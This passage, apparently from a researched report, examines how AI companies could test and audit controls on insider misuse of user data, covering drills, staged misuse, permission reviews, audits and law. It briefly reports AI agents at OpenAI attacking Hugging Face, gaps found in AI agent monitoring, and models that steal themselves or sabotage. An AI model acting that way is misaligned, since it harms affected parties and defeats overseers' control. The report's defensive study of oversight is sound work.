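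Chinese authorities already receive the committees' annual reports, so they could produce better evidence by publishing the share of projects that each committee approved, changed and refused. An approval rate of 100% would be a reason to read a sample of a committee's files, though it would not prove that the committee was weak, since applicants may drop bad ideas before submitting them.

The expert panels offer another check, because they review projects that a committee has already approved. The share of approvals they overturn would roughly measure how often committees miss something. That figure would be too low if experts tended to defer to the committee's opinion, which is among the papers they receive. It would also not count good projects that committees had wrongly refused.

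A fairer comparison would give every committee the same invented application with a known flaw, such as a plan that lets 400 people open private conversations when 40 would be enough. If 30 of 40 committees objected, their success rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. MIIT could then send a similar application after a year of training to see whether the committees had improved. The committees would have to believe that the application was real, since members who knew they were being tested would probably read it more carefully than usual.

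## Testing the controls with trials, staged misuse and drills

Hospitals have produced better evidence than AI companies about whether internal controls change what staff do. Hospital employees can see strangers' private information, as can the contractors who read chatbot conversations, and two large medical centres have run controlled experiments on their own staff. A single warning email almost ended repeated snooping in patients' records at one centre, while security training made very little difference at the other.

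### A warning email to staff who had snooped

Between January and July 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial in which the hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the incident. The email told them that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

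Of the employees who got the warning email, 4 (2%) made another improper lookup by the end of July. Of those who did not get it, 90 (40%) reoffended, making 326 more improper lookups between them. At the same 40% rate, about 88 of the warned employees would have reoffended.

In 313 of those 326 lookups, the employee reopened the same patient's record. The hospital's rules forbid staff to open the records of relatives, friends and colleagues without written authorisation, so many of these employees were probably checking on somebody they knew.

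The write-up is careless in places. Its title calls the trial nonrandomised, but according to its methods section the hospital chose the 219 at random, and MedPath's copy of the trial's registry entry, *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, also calls it randomised. The description of the statistics refers to Medicaid costs at different kinds of hospital, which are unrelated to the trial. The difference between 2% and 40% is far too big to be chance, but these mistakes make it harder to trust that the hospital ran the trial as described. One of the three researchers also worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and MedPath lists the company as lead sponsor.

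Even with a perfect write-up, the trial would count only the lookups that the software caught. The email told people that the hospital could see their lookups, so somebody who still wanted to look could have borrowed a colleague's login or asked a friend on the ward. Misuse may therefore have fallen less than the count did. The trial also covered only people whom the hospital had already caught once, so it doesn't show whether warnings deter a first offence.

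The result should carry over to an AI company that can already recognise an improper lookup. The hospital could because it knew who was treating each patient. An AI company has no equivalent record unless it requires staff to link each conversation they open to a task, such as a support request or an abuse report. Once it does, sending an automatic email takes almost no effort. The hospital's wording is worth copying because it is also fair to somebody who had a good reason for the lookup and forgot to record it.

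### Security training that barely worked

Phishing emails turn ordinary staff into manipulated insiders by tricking them into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre's security team sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023.

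The team had randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page. The page was either plain text or interactive, and its content was either general or about the email the person had just fallen for. The fifth group, the control group, saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake warning about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a fake notice about a change to the holiday policy. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

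Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, though they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, since people who finished the plain-text version did no better than those who abandoned it. The medical centre also required a yearly security course, and staff who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those overdue for it.

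That last finding is a problem for companies that present training records as evidence about their confidentiality rules. Such records show only that the training happened. UC San Diego Health's records would have looked good, since about 84% of its staff were up to date at any time.

The experiment covered only one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. The error message may have tipped off some people in the control group, and a mistake in the email filters forced the researchers to drop part of that group's data in two of the months. They also did not study whether training made staff report suspicious emails faster, which could matter because reports from colleagues exposed some of the worst misuse at Ring. But the main result agrees with other large randomised studies that Ho and colleagues review. A 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees found no benefit from this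 kind of training, and a smaller follow-up found that it worked no better than an email warning of consequences, so a reminder may have most of the effect of a lesson.

### Running such an experiment inside an AI company

A control group matters most when the test can change between rounds. If UC San Diego Health had trained everyone after the holiday-policy email and then sent the Outlook one, clicks would have fallen by 94%, and the training would have appeared highly effective.

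An AI company also needs enough people for a trial. If each person gets one fake email, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in clicks from 10% to 8.3% requires about 4,500 people per group, and few AI developers have that many staff. Detecting an effect as large as the hospital's, from 40% to 2%, would take about 20 people per group, but a company that catches 10 offenders a year would need four years to fill two groups.

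The hospital's design also has an ethical drawback. The hospital knew about 225 offenders and let them carry on, and patients suffered 326 more breaches. A company can avoid this by introducing a control in stages. It might put ten teams in random order, start two of them on the new control each month until all are covered in the fifth, and compare the teams that have it with those that do not yet. Because the order is random, the comparison would also avoid the problem at Ring, which tended to tighten its rules just after somebody had exposed a case.

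### Comparing who has access with who uses it

When an experiment is impractical, a company can still test each control directly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, offers the Insider Risk Mitigation Program Evaluation, a tool organisations can use to rate how mature their own programmes are. A high rating suggests that the parts of the programme exist, but the company still has to test whether they catch anyone.

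For access limits, the simplest test compares the people who hold a right with the people who used it for a recorded purpose. It needs the list of permissions, the access log and the record of assigned tasks. Every person falls into one of four groups:

| What the comparison finds | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Holds the right and used it only for recorded purposes | Leave it in place |
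| Holds the right and never used it | Remove it, with a quick way to get it back |
| Holds the right and used it at least once without a recorded purpose | Ask why |
| Opened the data without holding the right | Find out how, because the limit failed |

Suppose 400 people can open users' conversations. Over 90 days, 310 opened none, 82 opened them only for recorded purposes, and 8 opened at least one without a recorded purpose. The company could remove the 310 people's access with little disruption and question the eight. If 15 of the 310 ask for their access back over the following months, the other 295 evidently did not need it.

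Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) recommend checking permissions at least once a year and whenever somebody changes role. They wrote the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* at CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that has collected more than 3,000 insider cases. CISA takes a similar view in the guide it revised in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* reports that an effective programme controls and tracks access to limit both deliberate and accidental harm. Regular permission checks would probably have caught Jasmine Wang's access to an executive's email at OpenAI, which she says she had asked IT to remove nearly a year earlier.

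An insider can defeat the comparison by inventing a purpose, for example by opening a support request in the name of the person they want to spy on. The company should therefore check that a random sample of recorded purposes is genuine, for instance by confirming that the customer did write in. It should repeat the comparison every quarter with the same effort. If the share of openings without a genuine purpose falls from 4% to 1%, that is much better evidence of reduced misuse than a fall in complaints.

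### Synthetic records and staged misuse

To test whether its confidentiality rules are enforced, a company can plant synthetic records, such as invented users with invented conversations, and check whether anyone notices when someone opens them. No employee needs these records for their work, so nearly every access is worth asking about. The company has to keep the records out of its training data and statistics, and only a few people should know which ones they are.

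Synthetic records work best against people who browse. If 1 in every 500 records is synthetic, somebody who opens 1,000 records at random has about an 86% chance of opening at least one synthetic record. The Ring employee who searched for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" would have found one even sooner if Ring had given some invented cameras names like that. But somebody who looks up only an ex-partner will almost never open a synthetic record. The hospital's repeat offenders mostly went back to one patient, so invented patient records would have caught almost none of them.

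Catching that kind of misuse takes a staged lookup. A colleague volunteers their own account, and an authorised tester opens it without any task that would justify doing so. The company then records whether anybody asks the tester why, and how long that takes. Security staff can build similar tests from other cases:

| Real case | Harmless imitation | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Ring employee watching customers | Tester opens a volunteer's recordings without a task | Whether anybody asks why, and when |
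| Meta's exposed tables | Tester leaves invented staff records in an open folder | Time until an alarm; share of finders who report it |
| Alleged tampering at ByteDance | Tester tries to alter shared code used by a trial run | Whether the system refuses or a second person objects |
| Edit to Grok's instructions | Tester tries to change a trial chatbot's prompt at 3 a.m. | Whether the edit goes live, and for how long |
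| Recorder at OpenAI | Tester hides a dead device in a meeting room | Days until somebody finds it |

The open folder tests people as well as software. If 20 employees open the invented records and 12 report them, the confidentiality rule works for about 60% of people who come across something they should not see. Altering one harmless file in an approved dataset would test the fingerprint check in a similar way.

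Companies should also try the same misuse through an AI assistant by asking it to fetch a synthetic record that the tester has no right to open. Official guidance on this is limited. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that CISA's revised guide covers people who use AI to deceive employees, but not the risks from AI agents with their own access.

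In *Trends in Insider Risk Quantification*, a CERT presentation, Costa and Spooner (2021) encourage testers to "assume the identity of an insider". They suggest measuring how many alerts the software raises, how many are right, what share of the known warning signs it covers, and how long after an act the alert comes. But they want companies to test in a simulated office instead of on live systems. In the simulation, software can imitate staff who send email, browse the web and print documents. They estimate that a small version in the cloud costs less than $500 a month.

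Simulation is safe and easy to repeat, and it is the right way to test whether an alert goes off. It can't show whether a busy person reads the alert and acts on it. At Ring, a supervisor heard exactly what an engineer was doing and at first dismissed it as normal. A company should therefore start with simulation, then run a smaller number of tests on its live systems using synthetic data or volunteers' accounts.

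### Comparing approved plans with what projects did

An ethics review committee knows only what applicants tell it. To test whether its decisions have any effect, somebody has to compare the approved plans with what the projects did. The comparison should start with a sample of approved plans and check whether the projects followed them, then start with a sample of projects and check whether each matches an approved plan.

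1. Start from the access log. List every project that used personal data in the past quarter and check whether each has approval. If 60 projects used such data and 48 had approval, 12 went ahead without the committee.
2. Start from the approvals. Draw 20 approved projects at random and compare the data, people and purposes in each plan with the log. A project that planned for 40 people and gave access to 130 has outgrown its approval.

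Only the first check can find a project whose manager never applied. It could have helped settle Meta employees' complaint that nobody had shown them a completed review of the keystroke programme.

The company should also count what the committee decided. Suppose it received 50 applications, passed 39 unchanged, required changes to 9 and refused 2. After three months, the company should check whether the nine teams made the changes and kept to them. It should also check whether the two refused projects have restarted under another name. If the nine teams went back to their original plans, the required changes affected only their applications.

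Staff may stop proposing what they expect the committee to refuse, so the company should also compare a sample of early applications with recent ones. If staff now ask for less data and fewer people, the committee is probably influencing their plans before it votes.

### Unannounced drills

Drills test incident response. CISA's original 2020 guide asked organisations to improve their programmes through regular exercises and reviews, according to *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for Critical Infrastructure*. NITTF (2018), the US government's task force on insider threats, lists routine exercises as one sign of a mature programme. Gardner and colleagues want a response plan to set a timeline for every action, so the response in a drill can be compared with that timeline.

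An announced drill mostly shows whether people can follow a plan that they read the night before. In an unannounced one, an authorised tester misuses synthetic data and a timekeeper records four intervals:

1. Detection. The clock starts when the tester opens the first record, not at discovery as in Meta's four-hour figure, and stops when somebody raises a concern.
2. Containment. This ends when the tester can no longer reach the data. The tester has to sign in again and try, because Meta's first fix did not work.
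3. Scope reconstruction. The response team lists every account that it thinks the tester opened, and the timekeeper compares this with a sealed list of the real ones. If the tester opened 40 accounts and the team names 37, of which 34 are right, it has missed 6 people and would alarm 3 others for nothing.
4. Notice. The team writes the messages it would send to the people affected and gets them approved, but does not send them.

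Engineers can contain an incident on their own, but the last step also needs lawyers and the people who write to customers. Inside Privacy reports that CISA published advice in January 2026 on building insider threat teams from several disciplines.

A drill can hurt an innocent person if investigators suspect the wrong employee. The timekeeper should therefore have the power to stop the drill before anybody interviews a colleague, calls the police or contacts a customer. The tester should carry written authorisation for the same reason.

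Repeated drills can show whether a company's response is improving, provided their difficulty stays the same. Suppose a company runs four drills a year and responds faster in all four of this year's than in any of last year's. If nothing had changed, the chance of that would be only 1 in 70. But difficulty can vary widely. In San Diego, the same staff were about 17 times as likely to click on one phishing email as on another. A company that stages an easier theft in the second year will see a similar improvement even if its response is no better.

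### What thirty successes prove

A company's controls could catch all 30 staged misuses and still miss some cases. Controls that miss 10% of cases would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042).

Statisticians usually look for the highest miss rate, *m*, that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − *m*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The company can therefore be 95% confident only that its controls miss less than about 10% of cases like these. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is rough for small numbers of tests, so the table uses the full formula.

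| Staged misuses, all caught | True miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One miss in 30 would raise the limit to about 15%. The calculation assumes the tests are independent, but 30 lookups by one tester with one tool in one afternoon are closer to a single test. The limit also applies only to the kinds of misuse the company staged, so 30 successful tests on customer records don't show whether the controls would catch hidden recorders.

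A company can also use the detection rate from staged misuse to estimate how many real incidents occurred. Suppose the controls catch 12 of 30 staged misuses, or 40%, and the company recorded 6 real cases last year. The best estimate of the actual number is 15. With only 30 tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, which puts the actual number between about 10 and 26. That range doesn't account for chance variation in the 6 recorded cases. If real insiders hide better than testers do, the actual number is higher still. Giving a board the range of 10 to 26 is still more honest than giving it only the 6 recorded cases.

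### Why most people an alert flags are innocent

An alert can catch most misusers and still flag mostly innocent people, because misusers are rare. If an AI company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are misusing data, and its monitoring flags 90% of misusers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 50 innocent people and four or five misusers.

| | Number of people | Share flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
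| Misusing data | 5 | 90% | 4 or 5 |
| Innocent | 4,995 | 1% | About 50 |

Only about 1 in 12 flagged people has done anything wrong. A manager who hears that the system is "90% accurate" and treats an alert as proof will accuse about 50 innocent colleagues. If the system runs every month and its mistakes fall on different people each time, about 11% of innocent staff will get at least one false alarm within a year. Mika Aalto, whose company Hoxhunt sells security training, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", since everyone inside the organization has permission to be there.

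Catching 99% of misusers instead of 90% would hardly help, because the system would still flag 50 innocent people. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that number to about 5. A company can get much of that gain by adding a different kind of check before it tells anyone. If somebody compares each flagged lookup with assigned work, and this clears 95% of the innocent people while still catching 90% of the flagged misusers, about 4 misusers and 2 or 3 innocent people remain.

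Some signals rarely flag innocent people. Gardner and colleagues describe a research chemist who opened more than 15,000 documents and 20,000 abstracts containing trade secrets in the four months before he left for a competitor. He downloaded 15 times as much as the next heaviest user, so it would have taken little analysis to pick him out, but his employer noticed only after he had resigned. Running the logs of old cases like his through a new alert is an easy way to check whether it would have gone off in time.

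Staged misuse measures how often the controls catch somebody, but the company has to estimate the false alarm rate from real alerts, by investigating a random sample and recording how many had an innocent explanation. The hospital trial can't supply a typical false alarm rate because it counted only lookups that the hospital later confirmed as breaches.

With 50 innocent people for every 4 or 5 guilty ones, investigators should begin by asking an employee privately about a particular lookup. Gardner and colleagues warn that a company can never fully retract an allegation, because the people who heard it will remember it even if investigators clear the employee. They add that investigators can avoid drawing attention to one person by requesting a whole department's logs, and that routine random audits give investigators a normal reason to ask.

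### Do staged events resemble real ones?

A tester does not behave like a real insider. The tester has permission, has nothing to lose and usually doesn't hide, while a real insider may have years to learn which alerts exist. Costa and Spooner leave open how real is "real enough" for a given test. The answer can change the results considerably, as in the phishing tests, where two fake emails to the same staff produced click rates of 1.8% and 30.8%. Security staff who design both the controls and the tests will also tend to stage the misuse they have already thought of.

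These are better reasons to distrust a pass than to dismiss a failure, because controls that miss a clumsy tester will probably miss a careful thief. A company can learn more from passes by making the tests harder in steps. At first the tester opens a record without hiding it. Later the tester invents a support request to justify the lookup. Eventually a tester who knows the monitoring system gets a month to achieve a goal, such as copying ten synthetic conversations out of the building. The level at which the controls begin to fail is more useful to know than an average across all levels.

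Tests can also teach staff to ignore real alarms by assuming they are drills. The remedy is a rule that everybody treats an alarm as real until the timekeeper confirms it was a test, which should happen only after the team has finished its work.

Senior people are hard to include in drills. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* describes three rounds of fake emails at an Italian hospital, the first sent to 5,313 staff. The hospital left out its top managers because they knew about the exercise. Executives who approve a drill can't be surprised by it, but at an AI company they may have the widest access and the most power to override controls. A board could commission some tests without telling executives, or bring in outside testers.

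### What monitoring does to trust

Gardner and colleagues support monitoring but take this objection seriously. They warn that staff may come to see an insider risk team as trying to catch them out, and start hiding what they do or stop reporting colleagues. Managers may use monitoring data to judge productivity. Whistleblowers may not trust the company to treat them fairly. The investigators are insiders too, and one of them could use the system to frame a colleague or protect a friend.

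Monitoring could reduce reports from colleagues enough to cancel out its gains. Suppose colleagues report 30% of misuse without monitoring. The company then installs software that catches 20%, and resentful staff report only 10%. If the software and the staff detect misuse independently, together they catch 28%, slightly less than before.

The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Some studies that Ho and colleagues review found that some employees welcomed phishing tests as a chance to learn, while other studies found that too many warnings caused stress and fatigue. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their test results would not affect their jobs, which may have helped.

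Logging each time an employee opens a customer's conversation protects the customer and records little else about the employee. Meta's recording of keystrokes and screens collected far more about staff without protecting anyone. Logging access to conversations is also easier to defend to employees, since most of them have private conversations with chatbots themselves.

A company can tell staff that it plants synthetic records and stages misuse without telling them where or when. The tests become less realistic, because people who know about them may behave better, but the purpose of the controls is to deter misuse. The company should share results with staff only as totals and discipline nobody for missing a staged event. Employees who never open a synthetic record do nothing wrong by not reporting it, so the tests should count only people who opened one.

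Someone outside the investigators' team should review a log of the investigators' own lookups, and investigators should never treat contact with a regulator or the company's anonymous reporting channel as a warning sign. OpenAI's staff would have particular reason to want that rule in writing after the company dismissed three safety researchers. A company should also track how many concerns employees raise before and after any new monitoring begins. If those reports fall sharply and the software catches little of the staged misuse, the company should scale the monitoring back.

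## Audits, reports to regulators and outside assessors

A company that stages misuse and times its own drills still decides who hears about the results. Outsiders could rely more on those results if someone with less reason to flatter the company checked them. The checker could be an internal audit team that reports to the board, an independent auditor, a regulator that receives confidential reports, or outside assessors who work inside the company's offices. Other industries use all four, and AI companies have tried some of them. Most of the detailed plans come from papers published in 2025 and 2026.

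| Check | Who pays | What the checker sees | Evidence it produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | In principle everything, including logs and staff | Design and operation | The auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and outsiders rarely see the findings |
| Independent audit | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows, for weeks or months | Design, and operation in the areas sampled | The auditor softens findings to keep the client |
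| Confidential report | The company writes it; taxpayers fund the regulator | What the company writes | Mostly design, plus some counts | Nobody tests the claims |
| Assessors inside the company | Ideally their own funders; the company supplies desks, computers and staff time | Live systems, staff and documents within an agreed scope | Operation, through direct tests | The scope omits the risk, or the company controls what they publish |

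Audits, reports to regulators and outside assessments don't normally produce evidence that a control reduces insider risk, though an auditor, regulator or assessor can confirm that a company honestly compared staff with and without the control.

### An internal audit team

Internal auditors check other departments and report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. The company can employ them, hire an outside firm, or put a small team under a chief audit executive who brings in specialists. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) think the mixed arrangement offers AI developers the best balance of independence, expertise and secrecy, because the chief auditor can keep the most sensitive material in-house. The mixed arrangement takes more coordination than the other two. A company can also switch arrangements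 later. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced team to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

The evidence from an internal audit depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. They can judge a control's design from policies, organisation charts and system documents, but they need interviews, incident records and logs to find out whether it operates in practice. Auditors who see the access policy but not the access log can judge only whether the policy is sensible. Gomez and colleagues want auditors in that position to state openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

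Internal audit suits insider risk quite well. Logging, access limits and incident response change more slowly than models do, so findings about them stay valid longer, and ordinary IT auditors already know how to examine them. The usual yearly cycle may still be too slow for a company that hires hundreds of people between audits and has to give each of them permissions. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after an unexpected event. Meta's failed first fix in June would have justified one.

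An audit that covers only committees and paperwork can pass a company whose technical controls do not work. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited a known software flaw that it had not patched. Auditors may also lack independence, because few people understand a company's training systems well enough to audit them, and some of those people built the controls. Banking supervisors address this problem with a waiting period before someone may audit their old team. Reporting to the board also achieves little where the chief executive controls it, and China's internal ethics committees similarly depend on their employers.

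### An independent audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks on one AI system and largely believes what the company tells it. The next level takes months and includes interviews, samples of logs, and records of past incidents and internal decisions. Auditors at this level can find gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine, assuming those areas are typical and the company is not deceiving them. The top two levels involve continuous access and aim to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026 they thought the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Their loose cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level, $1 million or more for the next, and several million dollars a year for the top two.

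These levels mainly measure protection against a dishonest company, but with insider risk an honest company can also be mistaken. In 2018, Ring's managers could have truthfully told an auditor that they knew of no further spying. To find out whether staff are misusing user data, an auditor therefore has to read the logs and check that the staff recorded there could not edit them. The lowest level would not normally include this work, so the second is probably the minimum needed.

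Brundage and colleagues include theft of customer data by insiders in their scope. They also warn that an audit can reach wrong conclusions about a company even if its findings about the part it examined are correct. For example, a company may protect its public product well but leave its training systems and internal code repositories exposed, which an audit of the product would not reveal.

Organisations that assess AI get most of their money from philanthropy and AI companies, which is a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues fear the "rubber stamping" that they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies have sound controls, and a strict auditor passes 95% of the sound companies and 10% of the others. A company that passes then has about a 90% chance of being sound. If fear of losing clients leads the auditor to pass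 60% of the unsound companies instead of 10%, that chance falls to about 61%, little better than the 50% a reader would assume without an audit.

Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay for outside assessments instead of the company being assessed. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which of these works and recommended none of them. Under its court order, Ring pays for its assessor, but the FTC can reject the one Ring proposes.

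Conventional security audits may be the best outside check now in use on everyday misuse of user data. Brundage and colleagues describe these audits, such as SOC 2, as mature and widespread, while checks on AI-specific assets such as model weights are far less developed. OpenAI's SOC 2 report should therefore contain evidence that the company's controls operated in practice, but the public cannot read it.

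### A confidential report to a regulator

Delaney and colleagues' April 2026 guide to reporting on internal models describes what a developer should tell regulators about insiders. It groups the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

| Question | Evidence the report would contain |
|---|---|
| Means: what could an insider do with the company's internal models? | Tests of how much more these models help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than public ones do; whether they refuse clearly harmful requests from staff |
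| Motive: might somebody want to? | Background checks for high-risk jobs; known breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how the company spots worrying behaviour, and how many people it flagged |
| Opportunity: could they do it unnoticed? | Who may query, retrain or copy the models, with a head count for each; how many people can use versions without safety filters; logging, approval rules and limits on copying; training against manipulation; tests that imitate an insider with a foreign state's help; past breaches |

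The developer would update the report every three months, and within 14 days of any change that undermined its earlier argument that the model was safe to use internally. The developer would have to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain any evidence it left out, since a regulator could not otherwise tell whether the company had left something out deliberately or had not known about it.

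Delaney and colleagues would put all of this in a separate confidential annex to keep it from malicious insiders. They note that companies rarely publish the results of authorised break-in tests for the same reason, and that a misbehaving AI system might also read a public report.

Companies have a strong reason to keep alert rules secret, but a weak one for hiding how many people have access. A thief gains almost nothing from learning that 40 people can copy a model's weights, but outsiders could use that number to compare companies and see whether access was growing. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the approximate number of employees with access to internal models as a useful disclosure. They also ask for the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, which is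 directly relevant to tampering. They propose that companies publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties.

The annex is an incomplete measure of insider risk. For software that watches AI agents, Delaney and colleagues ask what fraction of known bad behaviour it catches and how often it raises false alarms. For the monitoring of people, they ask only whether the company logs everything and looks for unusual patterns. A regulator cannot interpret the number of employees flagged without a detection rate, which staged misuse tests could supply.

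The other gap is that Delaney and colleagues exclude harm that insiders cause without using internal models. Neither an employee who reads strangers' conversations nor a recorder hidden in a meeting room would appear in the annex.

A regulator reading a report also sees only the company's description of its controls, not the controls themselves. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is worth little if regulators lack the capacity to assess what they receive.

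### Assessors inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, favour giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. Because the evaluators use company computers on company premises, a developer can show them systems that it would not open to remote testers. They can try to defeat a control and, if they succeed, ask the person who built it why, then try again after the repair. Such tests give stronger evidence that a control works than documents do.

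Embedded assessments began only in 2026. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, but could not question the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive promised them ongoing access.

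In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI said it had already patched those that affected its live safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review's terms show how limits on publication can weaken an assessment. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's patches.

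Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter and to keep editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also cite a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside organisations that assess AI systems. Under that standard, evaluators avoid large commercial ties to the company and payment that depends on the result.

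Companies have reasons to be cautious about outside assessors. A US federal court once ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, so a frank assessment could become evidence against the company that invited it. Embedded evaluators also have authorised access to premises and data, so they are insiders too. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging what they do, limiting what they take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. US law already makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they have examined. An evaluator under such terms might pose less risk than an engineer who can join a competitor immediately.

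Evaluators who stay a long time may grow friendly with the people they assess. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and rotates them. Staff may also say less when an evaluator is in the room. OpenAI's dismissal of its technical contact for METR, whatever the reason, has probably made some of its employees more careful about what they tell outsiders.

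For protecting user data, the biggest weakness of Charnock and colleagues' proposal is its scope. They recommend that evaluators start with the monitoring of AI agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended, because companies now rely heavily on AI internally and recent incidents have been serious. An evaluator could examine all three without checking which employees open customers' conversations.

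Outside evaluators would not need much more access to test whether a company's controls catch improper lookups of user accounts. An evaluator could stage such lookups on volunteers' accounts, on days known only to the evaluator. Surprise matters because a company could tidy its list of permissions in the week before a scheduled visit. Food and drug factories already receive unannounced inspections.

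### What developers say their security covers

Delaney and colleagues write that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. They quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excludes such insiders from the scope of ASL-3, the security standard the company was applying. Anthropic said that stopping them would take investment "beyond what we've currently achieved".

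That sentence is more useful than a general promise of least privilege because it specifies an attacker the controls are not meant to stop. The exclusion is also worrying, because Martin and Mercer think insiders directed by a capable outside group could do the most harm. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 sets a broader aim, that safeguards should withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)", but stating that aim does not show how close the company is to meeting it.

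A company that excludes sophisticated insiders should still be able to catch an engineer who acts alone with ordinary permissions. Nothing alleged about Ring, ByteDance or Grok required a foreign intelligence service, and the circuit board in the OpenAI recorder was on sale for $24. It would help if companies described in advance the insider they should be able to catch, for example one employee with a month to prepare and no outside help. Otherwise a company can call almost any successful insider sophisticated after the event.

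Published documents are also vague about who is responsible. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modeled a typical company using leading developers' public safety frameworks, other public documents and laws. They found plenty of detail about enforcement, such as access controls and code review, but no named person or team that decides the access policy or handles incident reports. Companies may well have such people without saying so. If they have none, nobody is watching for the slow growth of permissions, since code reviewers look at one change at a time.

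### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly the same text on safety frameworks, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using their own models internally. Developers must also summarise their assessments of internal use for the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must follow the framework they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard for it.

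California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers, a financial news site, reported in November 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that no other state had required annual independent audits of these developers, and that the first ones are due in 2028. The usefulness of these audits will depend largely on how specific each developer's framework is. If a framework promises a quarterly review of who can copy model weights, the auditor can ask for the four reviews, whereas almost anything would satisfy a promise of "appropriate access controls".

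The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with insiders more directly. Developers that sign it must protect their models against insider threats, which under the code include AI models that steal themselves or commit sabotage. They must also describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must also assign responsibility for checking their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit team could do this, but the code does not require one. The code requires outside evaluators to test models, but not to check staff. Signing is voluntary, and as of January 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

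| Rule | Insider harm it can reach | Does it reach ordinary misuse of user data? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | An insider using an internal model in a way that could cause a catastrophe | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar harms, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Only if the developer chooses to cover it in its framework |
| EU code of practice | Theft or sabotage of a model | Not directly |

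The threshold explains most of the last column. ByteDance sought about $1.1 million from its former intern, roughly a thousandth of the damage that counts as catastrophic in California. An insider who poisoned a widely used model might reach the threshold, but one who read a thousand strangers' conversations would fall far short of it.

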